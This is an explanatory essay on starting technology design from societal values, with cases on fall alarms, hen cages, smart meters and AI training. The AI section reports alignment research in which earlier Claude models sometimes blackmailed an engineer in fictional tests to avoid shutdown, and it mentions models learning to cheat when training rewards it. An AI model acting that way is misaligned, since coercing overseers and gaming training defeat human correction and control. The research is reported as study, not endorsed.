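# Starting technology design from societal values rather than technical feasibility

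## What does it mean to begin a design with values?

In value-first specification, people decide which societal goals a technology must serve before they choose the technology, and derive its requirements from those goals. In capability-first development, engineers extend what a technology can do and then look for uses. The choice between the two approaches comes up in energy, medicine, transport and software, and more recently in artificial intelligence (AI). Philosophers, engineers and science officials have argued over it since at least the 1940s.

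An invented case shows what turns on the order. A town council worries about older residents who fall at home and lie on the floor for hours before anyone finds them. It writes a brief for suppliers:

> Within three years, any resident over 75 who falls at home must get help within an hour, whatever their income and without losing their privacy at home.

A company in the same town has just developed a cheap camera chip that recognises the posture of a human body in the dark. Its managers write a brief as well:

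> We have a camera chip that recognises human posture in the dark. Find the best product we can build on it for older people living alone.

| Option | Council's brief | Company's brief |
|---|---|---|
| Wrist alarm that senses a fall, with neighbours on a rota to answer it | In | Out: no camera |
| Camera that streams video to a call centre | Out: no privacy at home | In |
| Camera that sends an alarm but no images | In, if someone answers the alarm | In |
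| Sleep tracker | Out: brings no help | In |
| One phone call a day | Out: a fall after the call waits until tomorrow | Out: no camera |
| Handrails and better lighting | Out: prevents falls but brings no help | Out: no camera |

Only the camera that sends no images meets both briefs, so that product alone wouldn't reveal which brief its designers started from. The briefs differ in what they exclude and in what their writers would count as failure. The company could sell a hundred thousand sleep trackers and call the project a success even if residents who fell were still left lying on the floor. Starting from a societal goal doesn't guarantee choosing the right one, though. Handrails might prevent more harm than any alarm, but the council's brief excludes them because its writer was thinking about the hour after a fall.

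### Values, needs, goals and specifications

In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning define a value as whatever "a person or group of people consider important in life", with examples ranging from clean air to morning tea. Their method, value sensitive design, accounts for human values throughout the design of a technology and gives the most weight to morally important values. In *Design for values*, the Delft philosopher van de Poel (2024) considers such definitions incomplete, because some people find it important to treat others differently based on race, gender or age, and that does not make discrimination valuable. He defines values as what people have reason to value, whether or not they actually value it.

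A societal value is something a community considers good for its shared life, such as public health, privacy or fair treatment. Van de Poel's warning applies here too, because a whole community can be wrong about what is good. A need belongs to particular people in a particular situation. For example, someone lying on a bathroom floor needs a way to call for help. A goal is an outcome someone commits to bringing about, such as help within an hour, and a value is the reason for pursuing it. A specification states what a system must do or be, precisely enough that an engineer can check a design against it. Designers need several steps of reasoning to turn "respect the resident's privacy" into a specification such as "no image leaves the device".

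A capability is what a system can do under test conditions. (The economist Amartya Sen uses the word differently, for what a person is able to do and be.) A benefit is an improvement in people's lives compared with what would have happened without the technology. A system can be highly capable and bring little benefit. *ICT and Value Sensitive Design* (van den Hoven, 2007) describes a live audio and video link between firefighters and an emergency medicine centre. The equipment worked well in tests, but the tests also showed that firefighters and emergency doctors disagreed about what the firefighters should do at the scene, because the two professions had different priorities. Any benefit from the link depended on an agreement about roles, which the two groups had not made.

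### Feasible now, feasible later, affordable

Technical feasibility is whether people can build something with the knowledge, time and money they have, so it changes over time. A wrist alarm is feasible now, and a sensor that never mistakes a nap for a fall may become feasible later if research goes well. Feasibility covers only the money needed to make something work at all. Affordability is whether people can pay to supply it to everyone the goal covers, year after year. A night nurse in every older person's home is feasible now in the sense that nothing remains to be invented, but no town could pay for it.

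Planners go wrong when they rely on a future solution as if it already existed. Batya Friedman, the founder of value sensitive design, gives an example in *What Are We Building, and Why?* (Hendrix, 2023). When she was an undergraduate, nuclear engineers told her not to worry about radioactive waste. People had just landed on the moon, they said, so somebody would solve the waste problem within ten years. Decades later, the waste is still in the ground. She told the story to warn against building a society on AI before anyone has dealt with its demand for energy, water and minerals.

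The opposite mistake is to treat today's limits as permanent. Van den Hoven's definition of innovation, reproduced in *Value Sensitive Design*, a set of slides from the Dutch engineers' society KIVI, guards against this. He defines innovations as new physical, conceptual or institutional designs that "expand the set of relevant feasible options" for solving moral problems. Both a new sensor and a rota of neighbours who answer alarms would qualify. Designers can therefore change some of what is feasible, and a value can be their reason for doing so.

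### A strong, a moderate and a weak claim

People who call for design to begin with values may mean one of three things, and they often shift between them. The strong claim is that values alone determine the specification, and designers consider feasibility afterwards. The moderate claim is that values set the direction and feasibility shapes the means. The weak claim is that values are a check on designs chosen for other reasons.

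The claims lead to different decisions when a requirement can't yet be met. Suppose no wearable or wall-mounted device can yet tell a fall from a nap unless a person looks at an image. A council that holds the strong claim keeps the requirement that "no image leaves the device" and waits for an invention that can meet it. A council that holds the moderate claim keeps the value of privacy but asks whether a different requirement would serve it, perhaps one that lets a nurse see a blurred outline only after an alarm and has the device then delete it. A company that holds the weak claim takes the camera as given and treats privacy as a condition the product must satisfy, for which a consent form may be enough.

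The strong claim appears mostly in slogans. According to the Encyclopedia of Chicago, the world's fair of 1933 had the unofficial motto "Science Finds, Industry Applies, Man Conforms." Sixty years later the cognitive scientist Don Norman reversed it. His motto for the twenty-first century, given in *Human Centered Design*, is "People Propose, Science Studies, Technology Conforms." Read literally, it leaves no room for feasibility, though Norman has also argued that technology comes first in the great breakthroughs, so the motto doesn't capture his whole view. Will Allen, in Learning for Sustainability's *Designing AI for the wider world*, sounds nearly as strict when he writes that AI developers should start from what they are trying to achieve rather than from what the technology can do. But he grants that technical capability can be relevant, and denies only that it is a purpose in itself.

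None of the leading authors fully defends the strong claim, and some of their writing counts against it. Van den Hoven, Miller and Pogge report in *Designing in Ethics* that applied philosophers no longer find prescriptions deduced from ethical theories particularly helpful with real problems. Deriving a specification from values alone would be much the same kind of deduction.

Most of them make the moderate claim. Friedman and her co-authors advise designers to start with a value, a technology or a context of use, whichever is most central to their work, and their own projects vary accordingly. One began with a value, informed consent, and asked what it required of the way web browsers handle cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise returning visitors. The team drew five criteria for consent from the ethics literature and redesigned a browser to meet them. After trials of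 the redesign, they kept the value but added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, because people who face too many requests for consent start answering by rote. Another project, UrbanSim, began with a technology, the computer simulation of cities, and with the planning meetings where officials would use it. Values came in soon afterwards. Some residents cared a great deal about walkable neighbourhoods, and to answer their questions the programmers had to model the city at a finer scale than they would have needed for car traffic alone.

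Value sensitive design therefore differs from value-first specification. The cookie project is an example of both, while UrbanSim is value sensitive design but not value-first. Any evidence that value sensitive design works does not automatically support the stricter requirement that values come first.

Van de Poel is also a moderate because he thinks new technology can change what a value requires. A safety specification for a steel ship differs a good deal from one for a ship made of plastics and composites, so nobody could have written the second before those materials existed. Kenneth Fleischmann takes a similar view of AI in the University of Texas at Austin's *Designing AI Technologies that Benefit Society* (2019). He warns that the technically "best" solution, usually the most accurate or efficient one, may not be good for people, and he wants researchers to ask what they can do and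 what they should do as part of the same inquiry.

Van den Hoven comes closest to the strong claim. In his history of computing, the computers of the 1960s and 1970s were "solutions looking for problems". In the 1980s and 1990s, after many failed projects and bad investments, developers began to take account of users and organisations, but only as "mere constraints" on getting a system to work. This is the weak claim in practice, and he calls it minimal. By 2007 he saw a new phase in which people's values and social problems were starting to drive research itself. His example was CITRIS, a Californian institute with 320 million dollars and a research agenda determined by social problems. Yet he also asks ethicists to examine the engineering process and list its degrees of freedom, the points at which designers could have chosen otherwise. Drawing up that list requires knowing what is feasible,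 so he belongs with the moderates.

The strong and moderate claims face different objections. If a critic shows that no one can write a sound specification without knowing about materials and methods, that refutes the strong claim but not the moderate one. A weakness of the moderate claim is that once feasibility may reshape a specification, someone has to say how much a value can be reshaped before it stops guiding the design. A council that relaxed its privacy requirement each time an engineer complained, for example, would end up with the company's camera.

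### Users' needs and ethics review

User-centred design is easily confused with design that begins with values, because it also starts with people rather than machines. Norman (2018), in *People-Centered (Not Tech-Driven) Design*, describes a version in which designers start from people's needs and abilities, then repeatedly test rough prototypes with users. Norman credits this approach with the modern airliner cockpit, whose displays and controls suit what pilots can actually do, whereas earlier ones led pilots to make errors.

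A focus on usability can miss harms that don't make a system harder to use. Friedman and her co-authors borrow an example from the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen of a system that looks for fraud by asking people who apply for unemployment benefit a long series of personal questions and comparing the answers. The system might be very easy to use and still be unacceptable because it invades privacy.

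User-centred design can also miss people who are not users, even when designers practise it faithfully. Value sensitive design separates direct stakeholders, who work with a system or its output, from indirect stakeholders, who don't but are still affected by its use. Friedman, Kahn and their colleagues studied large screens that show workers in windowless offices a live view of the plaza outside. The workers are the users, so a designer who attended only to their needs would overlook the privacy of the people filmed in the plaza. The council's fall alarm has indirect stakeholders too, including the visiting daughter and the cleaner, whom a camera would record. The border between the two approaches is not sharp, since Norman also writes about the needs of societies and humanity.

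Ethics review happens later than design for values, because the committee judges a finished proposal. If the company submits its camera, the committee can approve it, refuse it or attach conditions, but has no occasion to suggest handrails. Van de Poel describes design for values as part of a shift from assessing technology to steering it. Van den Hoven uses the term "front-loading ethics" to mean doing the ethical thinking while the architecture and requirements can still change.

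Review of a finished product comes late, and it can also miss design choices that are no longer visible. Van den Hoven describes mapping software that calculates which way water flows across a landscape. To make the calculation possible, its programmers had the software fill in every hollow in the ground. Many such hollows are isolated wetlands, home to species found in few other places, and the software removed these wetlands from maps that planners use to decide what to build where. The programmers had not foreseen this, and a committee reviewing the finished software would probably have seen accurate rivers and nothing to object to.

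### Where the approach came from

Value-first designers oppose a tradition whose classic statement is *Science the Endless Frontier*, a report to the American president at the end of the Second World War by Vannevar Bush (1945), who directed the government's wartime research office. Bush called basic research "the pacemaker of technological progress". *Completing the Bush Model*, by Stokes, explains that he also believed applied research would drive out pure research wherever the two mixed. Together these convictions imply a sequence in which scientists look for general laws without regard to use, technology follows from what they find, and uses follow from the technology. Congress created the National Science Foundation in 1950, and according to Carnegie Science, Bush's model of public funding, independent execution and review on merit was the template for American science policy for the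 rest of the century. Bush cared about public benefit and promised better health, more jobs and a stronger defence in his report, but he differed from value-first designers on what has to come first.

Some people who worked on computers had doubts early on. Friedman and her co-authors cite two of them. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in the 1950s against worshipping new gadgets as if they were our masters. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum complained in 1972 that technology asks "will it work?" where a simple man asks "is it good?"

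Friedman came to the subject by studying bias. In the early 1990s she and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum began to examine systems such as those airlines used for reservations, where the order of flights on the screen favours some carriers. In a 1996 paper, they traced bias to three sources. Designers may carry over existing social prejudice. They may also introduce bias through a technical decision that looks innocent. For example, if a screen lists patients who need an organ in alphabetical order and the person searching stops at the first match, a patient whose name begins with Z is less likely to be chosen. Or bias may emerge later, when people use a system in a setting or for a population its designers did not anticipate. Friedman recalled to Hendrix that the journal did not quite know what to do with the paper and that other researchers were slow to cite it. It became the opening chapter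 of a collection she edited, which its publisher, CSLI Publications, presented as a case for making value-sensitive design part of the culture of computer science. If ordinary engineering decisions put values into software whether or not anyone intends it, designers may as well choose those values deliberately.

The Dutch school came to the same conclusion from law and moral philosophy. Van den Hoven credits officials at the Dutch and Canadian data protection authorities, who saw in the 1990s that lawyers could never check every use of personal data by hand and that software would have to handle part of compliance. He also drew on John Rawls, whose theory of justice sets out principles for designing a society's basic institutions, and proposed that ethicists extend the same thinking to technology. At Delft, he and van de Poel took the idea well beyond computing. Van de Poel uses "design for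 values" as an umbrella term for value sensitive design, privacy-by-design and several related methods, and points to applications as varied as biorefineries, healthcare drones and care robots. Researchers from the American and Dutch groups met at a workshop in 2016. In *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop*, Friedman, Harbers and colleagues (2021), including van den Hoven, set out the problems they thought the method still had to solve.

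## How does a societal value become a technical specification?

To design a cage for "animal welfare", engineers need a requirement they can test, such as 750 square centimetres of space per hen. Getting from the value to that number takes several decisions, each of which could have been made differently. In 2013 van de Poel proposed the value hierarchy to lay these decisions out in order, with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. A norm is something designers must do or bring about to respect the value in a particular setting.

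### From animal welfare to square centimetres

Van de Poel's main example is housing for laying hens. Engineers first designed the battery cage to produce cheap eggs, and their requirements dealt with matters such as eggs per hen and the feed each egg took. Critics objected to how the birds lived, but "animal welfare" was too vague to change a drawing. Ethologists, who study how animals behave in natural surroundings, gave it more content. The derivation runs as follows:

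1. The value is animal welfare.
2. Ethologists take welfare to mean that a hen can meet her "ethological needs", which they identify by watching what hens do in natural conditions.
3. The needs lead to norms. A hen should have enough living space, a nest to lay in, somewhere to scratch and take dust baths, and a perch to rest on.
4. Officials turn the norms into requirements. "Enough living space" becomes at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen, and a height of at least 40 centimetres over at least 65 per cent of the area.

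The figure of 450 square centimetres comes from older European rules and is about three-quarters of a sheet of A4 paper. Ethologists identify the needs from facts about hens, and officials then consider facts about cages when they choose the numbers. For instance, a cage floor slopes so that eggs roll out, which is presumably why the height rule covers only part of the floor.

Van de Poel calls step 2 conceptualising, or saying what a value means in general. Steps 3 and 4 are specifying, or saying what it requires in one setting. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), an account of a lecture he gave, includes a complaint that his three-level diagram has no place for step 2. The complaint is fair, because a different conception of welfare could lead to different norms. Someone who defines welfare as how hens feel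 might measure their stress and find that some natural behaviours matter much less than others.

Van de Poel illustrates how much depends on this step with an app that handles health data. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible, store it anonymously and delete it after a while. If privacy means control over one's own data, the app needs a screen where users decide who sees what, and a database that records their decisions. On a third view, privacy means that information goes only where people consider it appropriate, so a doctor may see a diagnosis but an employer may not. Designers who hold this view must first find out what people expect, then build those expectations into the app. These conceptions can conflict. For example, recording users' decisions gives them control but adds to the personal data the app stores, which is a drawback if privacy means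 secrecy.

### Specifying, and "for the sake of"

Designers specify a norm by stating requirements that would satisfy it in the case at hand. Each requirement serves a norm, and each norm serves a value that people want for its own sake, never the other way around. For example, a farmer installs a perch so that the hens can rest, and wants them to rest for the sake of their welfare.

The figure of 450 square centimetres can't be deduced from the norm that hens need "enough living space", because the number adds something that the norm doesn't contain. A person can therefore accept that animal welfare matters and that hens need space, but still reject 450 as far too little. The 2013 paper offers two tests for such disputes. Each norm should be a fitting response to the value, and the norms together should be enough to do it justice. These tests rule out some specifications, but several often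 pass both.

Designers can also build the hierarchy from the bottom, by taking a requirement and asking what it is for. In the town council's project for residents who fall at home, the requirement "no image leaves the device" serves the norm that strangers shouldn't be able to watch a resident in her own home, and that norm serves privacy. The requirement that the product contain the company's camera chip serves the company's sales. Asking this exposes values that nobody wrote down and helps people find out where they disagree. For example, two council members may share a conception of privacy and differ only over whether a blurred outline counts as an image.

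### One law, three specifications

A single value can lead to different specifications. The European Union's *Council Directive 1999/74/EC* (1999), which aims to protect laying hens, sets separate minimum standards for three kinds of housing.

| | Unenriched cage | Enriched cage | Alternative systems, such as barns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space per hen | 550 cm² of cage | 750 cm² of cage, 600 cm² of it usable | 1,111 cm² usable (at most nine hens per m²) |
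| Nest | No requirement | A nest | One for every seven hens, or 1 m² of group nest for up to 120 |
| Perch | No requirement | 15 cm per hen | 15 cm per hen |
| Litter | No requirement | Enough to peck and scratch | 250 cm² per hen, over at least a third of the ground |
| Status | Illegal from 2012 (later in Mayotte) | Legal | Legal |

The unenriched cage fails van de Poel's second test because it gives a hen some space but no nest, perch or litter, all of which ethologists had identified as needs. The other two specifications cover the same norms and differ mainly in quantity, so the hierarchy doesn't show which of them is right. British practice still includes both. The RSPCA's *Laying hen standards comparison* gives 600 square centimetres of usable space as the legal minimum for a caged hen, while the charity's own standard for indoor hens requires 1,111.

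The three columns differ in how much of the existing cage lawmakers took as given. For the unenriched cage, they temporarily accepted the industry's equipment and adjusted its dimensions. For the enriched cage, they kept the cage and required furniture in it. The last column is the only one in which they set requirements without assuming a cage.

At the Delft lecture, someone asked whether a designer who cares about animal welfare should refuse to design a battery cage and look for another solution. According to the Delft Design for Values Institute, van de Poel replied that the question of what to design is morally important but that his approach doesn't cover it. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants specifications to start from values, because a team can draw up a careful hierarchy for a product it chose for other reasons without learning that a better product was available.

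A requirement can state the norm itself instead of a number. The directive defines litter as "any friable material enabling the hens to satisfy their ethological needs". A supplier can therefore offer a material that nobody had thought of in 1999, but an inspector has to judge whether hens can scratch and bathe in it. The same trade-off appears in IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide for developers of farm technology. Its worked example starts from users' autonomy, moves to the norm that a system must not steer their decisions, and ends with requirements such as always revealing the options and showing the pros and cons of each. A tester can easily check that a screen lists the options, but it is much harder to check that it presents the pros and cons without steering the farmer.

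### Three investigations

A hierarchy records the result of a team's reasoning, but the team also needs to know whom to ask and what to test. Friedman and her colleagues divide value sensitive design into three kinds of investigation.

In a conceptual investigation, designers list the direct and indirect stakeholders, identify the values at stake and write a working definition of each value. In the project on browser cookies, the researchers concluded that informed consent requires disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement.

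In an empirical investigation, designers interview people, survey them or watch them use a prototype to gather evidence about what they understand, care about and actually do. The cookie team's sixth criterion, minimal distraction, came from such a study.

In a technical investigation, designers study the technology itself. They either examine how an existing system helps or hinders a value, or build a new system to support it. The cookie researchers did both. They assessed several years of Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer versions against their criteria, then modified a third browser, Mozilla.

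Technical facts enter the process mainly through the technical investigation, which doesn't have to come last. The researchers examined the old browsers before they designed anything, and learned which parts of consent needed work. For the fall alarm, an empirical investigation might show that residents take off a wrist alarm before a bath, when they are likely to slip. Engineers would then need to find out whether an alarm on the bathroom wall can detect a fall through steam, a technical question nobody had thought to ask.

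### The IEEE 7000 process

Value sensitive design leaves teams free to decide how to arrange these investigations. Companies often want a fixed procedure with documents that an auditor can inspect. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published such a procedure in 2021 as the standard IEEE 7000. It is closely related to value-based engineering, a method developed by the information-systems researcher Sarah Spiekermann. A company conforms to the standard by carrying out the process and keeping the records. The standard does not make any particular values compulsory or set a pass mark for the finished product.

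| Stage | What the team produces | Technical facts that enter |
|---|---|---|
| Concept of operations and context exploration | A description of the planned system, where people will use it and whom it affects | How the system would work, what data it needs, what it connects to |
| Values elicitation and prioritisation | A ranked set of values, each with its meaning in this context | The features in the description, which prompt ideas about harms and benefits |
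| Ethical requirements definition | "Ethical value requirements", and system requirements derived from them | What engineers can build and verify |
| Risk-based design | A list of threats to each requirement, and design measures against them | Ways the system can fail, and how well each measure works |
| Transparency management (throughout) | Information for stakeholders about how the team dealt with their concerns | What the team can explain about the system |

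To find the values, the team asks stakeholders questions from several ethical traditions: what good or harm the system would do (utilitarianism), how using it for years might affect people's character (virtue ethics), and which obligations it might lead someone to break (duty ethics).

Suppose the company takes its camera through the process. Stakeholders might mention the bathroom, so the team defines "privacy" more exactly as not being seen undressed. The ethical value requirement might be that no person sees an image of the resident unless she agrees. One system requirement would be that the device deletes every image within a second. In the risk stage, somebody points out that a later software update could switch on video streaming, so the engineers leave out the hardware that could transmit images.

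The team would end up with a better camera, but it described the camera before it asked about values, because the IEEE 7000 process starts with a description of the planned system. To use the standard for value-first specification, the council would have to write that description in terms as general as "a service that brings help within an hour" and leave open whether the service involves a device.

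### Working backwards from a described future

Backcasting leaves open how a societal value becomes a technical specification. The Canadian energy researcher John Robinson coined the word in 1982, as a contrast to forecasting. Forecasters start from the present and ask where current trends lead. Backcasters describe a future they want, in enough detail to tell whether it has arrived, then work backwards to what would have to happen first.

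The council's goal is that, three years from now, every resident over 75 who falls gets help within an hour. That requires a way to raise the alarm in every home and someone ready to respond, day or night. The town can't equip every home until a trial shows that false alarms are rare enough for the neighbours on the rota to keep responding. To run the trial, the council needs a supplier, fifty willing households and a limit on false alarms to put in the contract. It can start looking for the households this month.

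The result is a series of dated milestones, each of which can serve as a specification for the work that leads up to it. For example, the limit on false alarms is a technical requirement that comes from how much disturbance neighbours will put up with.

Planners need technical facts at the start, to rule out physically impossible futures, and at every link, to judge whether one milestone could lead to the next. A planner who can't connect two milestones may simply write "suitable sensor invented" between them. The engineers who told Friedman that somebody would solve the waste problem within ten years were relying on a path with this kind of gap. Backcasting makes such a gap easy to see, but it gives no reason to think that anyone will fill it.

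### When engineers train the behaviour

All these methods assume that engineers can build what the specification describes. In ordinary software, engineers write the instructions and can trace a requirement to the lines of code that fulfil it. A trained AI model has no such lines for most of what it does. Engineers choose examples and feedback, and a training procedure uses them to adjust the billions of numbers that determine the model's behaviour, so engineers can't correct unfair treatment by finding and changing a rule.

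One response is to specify only a system's inputs and outputs. *Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019) applies van de Poel's hierarchy in this way to a system that decides on mortgages. Each step is a statement that one thing counts as another in a given context. From the customer's point of view, for example, using only information the tax agency already holds counts as respecting privacy. The matching requirement is that nobody enters any other data, which an auditor can check without looking inside the model.

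Fairness was harder to specify because it could mean fairness between bank and customer, between one customer and another, or between this year's applicants and last year's. An auditor can check a rule about a single applicant using only that application, but needs data on many people over time to check that similar applicants get similar answers. Engineers might train a model on years of past decisions so that it roughly follows precedent, yet find it hard to monitor whether it ever strays by more than a set percentage. Technical facts therefore limit which requirements people can enforce, as well as which ones they can build.

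This approach suits a system with a narrow task. A general-purpose assistant gets requests that nobody has listed, so some developers write down the values themselves and train the model on the text. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and it has a central role in their training. In the hierarchy, the document supplies values and norms, and training has to replace the requirements and code that engineers would otherwise write.

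*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested how training affects a model's behaviour in fictional dilemmas where earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in very similar situations reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. Adding explicit ethical reasoning to the examples reduced it to about 3 per cent, and using nearly three times as much of this material reduced it to about 1 per cent.

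The researchers then tried training examples that were less like the test, in which the user faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice in line with the constitution. These worked equally well with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct. Most of the effect came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19 per cent. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, though none of them dealt with blackmail.

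A related experiment suggests why reasons help. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents discussing a written specification, then on examples of good behaviour. Models trained on identical examples could acquire different values, depending on which specification the earlier documents discussed. A set of examples, like a societal value, can be interpreted in several ways, so a model trained on examples alone may learn a value its developers did not intend.

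These results suggest that written values can work as a specification, but not a dependable one. Kutasov and colleagues found that even after such training, a model's answers differed depending on whether they asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think. They also warn that their tests cover a limited set of situations, and that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), from the same company, was more pessimistic. *Interpretability team priorities update* reports that alignment training, which is meant to give a model the intended values, often carries over poorly to new situations, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

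The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed, mostly in experiments on older and smaller models, that some kinds of training carry over much better than others. Lindsey was describing how often such training disappoints in general, in a statement of research priorities that reports no controlled comparison. For specification writers, Lindsey's judgement is more important, because a constitution has to hold in situations that its writers never tested. Lindsey adds that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, so developers can learn less from reading their output. The interpretability team is therefore working on ways to inspect models' internal activity directly.

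Developers learn some of the most important technical facts about an AI model after they finish its specification. A builder can tell from a drawing that a cage will be too small, but developers have to train and test a model before they know whether it behaves as specified, and the tests cover only a sample of what people will ask of it.

### What gets lost in translation

A specification can also fail when everybody meets it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) follows one value through the organisations behind a social media feed. A user wants meaningful connection. The recommendation system can't observe that, so its engineers measure engagement, such as clicks and time spent. The company's managers look at daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. Each measure is a proxy for the one before and has some link to it, since people tend to return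 to a place where they have friends. But people also return out of compulsion, and a count of daily users includes both groups.

In van de Poel's terms, nobody in this chain asks what the number of daily users is for. A manager who did would answer "revenue" sooner than "friendship". Edelman and colleagues see the same pattern in schools, where political pressure focuses attention on test scores, and parents and voters end up debating how to raise them. The aim of educating creative or well-rounded citizens is left out because nobody has put it in a form that parents and voters can use in the debate.

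A value can be lost even without commercial or political pressure. Engineers made light bulbs more efficient for the sake of sustainability, and each bulb met its specification, but people responded by putting more lamps in more places. The audience at van de Poel's lecture pointed out that designers break requirements down to the level of components, although achieving a value such as sustainability depends on the whole system.

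Edelman and colleagues blame part of the problem on the way designers represent values. Many systems represent them as preferences, which rank options without recording the reasons. The ranking can look the same for someone who scrolls for hours because she enjoys it and someone who can't stop. Written principles, including constitutions, name values but don't specify how they relate to each other. If a student asks an AI for the answers to a take-home exam, "be helpful" could mean supplying them, refusing, or explaining the ideas behind the questions, because the text alone doesn't specify how helpfulness relates to learning or honesty. The training results are a partial answer to this criticism, since a constitution that explains its reasons contains more structure than a slogan. But a developer who finds a bad answer still can't easily tell which principle the model misread.

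Their remedy is "thick models of value", structured representations that restrict what can count as a value and keep each value connected to the reasons for it. Grammar similarly restricts what counts as a sentence without determining what anyone says. A designer might accept only criteria that people consider part of living well, and exclude those that are only a means to something else. Others might require that a community actually practise a norm, that a value hold up from many people's points of view, or that a new value correct an error in an old one.

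The most developed example of turning a value into a specification is moral graph elicitation, in which a language model interviews people about a hard case. In one case, people were asked how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants first preferred an answer that quoted the Bible against it. When the interviewer asked what they would pay attention to in choosing a reply, they mentioned things like whether the girl could talk to trusted mentors with more life experience. The method records these considerations as values, then asks people which would be wiser to follow in that situation. This gives a designer something more specific than "family values" and less divisive than a for-or-against vote.

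Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples, and that nobody yet knows whether values collected this way can reliably guide an AI system. The restrictions are also less neutral than the comparison with grammar suggests. One version would exclude "acquiring wealth" because it is only a means, but a family that has never had money might reasonably object to the exclusion of its main concern.

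A better representation wouldn't by itself change what a company earns money from, either. The paper proposes intermediaries that would bargain on behalf of thousands of consumers and pay an AI company according to how much it had improved their lives, judged by their own values. But the intermediaries would have to measure that improvement, and a company whose income depended on the measure would have the same reason to maximize it that social media companies have to maximize daily active users. The paper lists resistance to manipulation as an open problem.

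## Why might a design that begins with values turn out better?

Supporters of value-first specification argue that a technology is easiest to change when it is new, that every design favours some values anyway, and that markets often reward the wrong inventions. Each argument faces a serious objection.

### A technology is easiest to change when it is new

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described the problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To keep a technology from doing harm, people have to know about the harm and be able to change the technology. At first they can change it but know too little about its effects to justify doing so. By the time they know about the harm, control has become "costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

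Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, reconstructs Collingridge's reasoning using Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 engineers could easily have changed the car's design, but nobody could foresee its effects on the air or on social life. Today everyone can see those effects, but changing cars would also mean changing the many things that depend on them.

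Collingridge presented this as a dilemma. Supporters of value-first specification turn it into an argument by adding the fourth step below:

1. A new technology is cheap to change, but once other things depend on it, changing it becomes expensive or impossible.
2. People learn most of a technology's effects only after many of them have started using it.
3. Anyone who waits for the effects must therefore pay for an expensive change or live with the harm.
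4. People can say what they want a technology to serve before they know its effects.
5. Designers should therefore settle the goals at the start, while acting on them is cheap.

The claim that change gets harder has good support. The political theorist Langdon Winner wrote in 1980 that early choices become fixed in "material equipment, economic investment, and social habit" (quoted in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, 2026). *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) goes further, arguing that in a complex system, early action based on limited information may prevent a harm that later, better-informed action can't.

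Addressing values late can delay a technology, as Dutch politicians learned when they tried to introduce smart meters. The Minister of Economic Affairs proposed a law that would have forced households to install meters that report their gas and electricity use in real time. The Senate blocked it on 7 April 2009. *Dutch Senate blocks mandatory meters* (van Staden ten Brink, 2009) reports that several senators feared hackers could intercept the data. Nearly two years later, the Senate passed a revised bill. According to Privacy First's *Opt-in, now that's clever!*, the meter was no longer compulsory, refusing one was no longer an economic offence, and companies could take readings only for certain purposes, such as billing or a house move.

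*Responsible innovation for smart metering standardisation* attributes the early failure of the Dutch meter standard partly to its developers' neglect of privacy and informed consent, and reports that people accepted the standard after these values were taken into account. But the smart meter bill might have failed even with excellent privacy protection. In a contribution to the debate published by the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer), a speaker pointed out that the minister herself no longer considered two of the bill's main benefits firm, namely lower energy prices and a 2 per cent energy saving.

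The case also fits Collingridge's dilemma imperfectly, because people could foresee the harm before homes across the country had the meters. Researchers at Tilburg University had compared the bill with the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, and senators had their report before the vote. If the minister had asked for such a report before drafting the bill, she might have saved much of the two years.

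The European Union's ban on AI "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes, came later in the life of the technology. The European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) that the ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. Lawmakers had left it out of the original AI Act and added it in an amendment that took effect in July. Anyone who knows what such an app is for can see the harm, so ignorance can't explain the delay. Knowing about a harm early helps only if somebody with the power to prevent it acts.

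The main objection to the timing argument is that not knowing a technology's effects early on also makes it hard to specify the right values early. A town that had made clean streets its goal in 1908 might well have welcomed the car, because it left no manure. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that such mistakes are hard to avoid because a new technology is still changing, and its effects appear only as people build it, use it widely and come to depend on it. An early specification may therefore omit the value that turns out to matter most, and people's values may change in the meantime.

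Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, reply that people can assess purposes before they can predict consequences. Much modern research has a practical purpose from the beginning, so critics can debate it while researchers are still setting their agenda. Debating the purpose would have been enough to condemn nudification apps, but it would have done little about the car, whose purpose was innocent.

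Collingridge's own remedy was to make decisions that are easy to reverse. He called a decision "corrigible" if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and correct it at little cost. He recommended keeping several options open, preferring low fixed costs, and building many small units instead of a few huge ones. Genus and Stirling recount that he studied nuclear power, high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle, and found that long lead times and heavy investment made mistakes expensive to correct. A council that followed his advice would rent fifty fall alarms for a year before signing a ten-year contract to wire every older resident's home.

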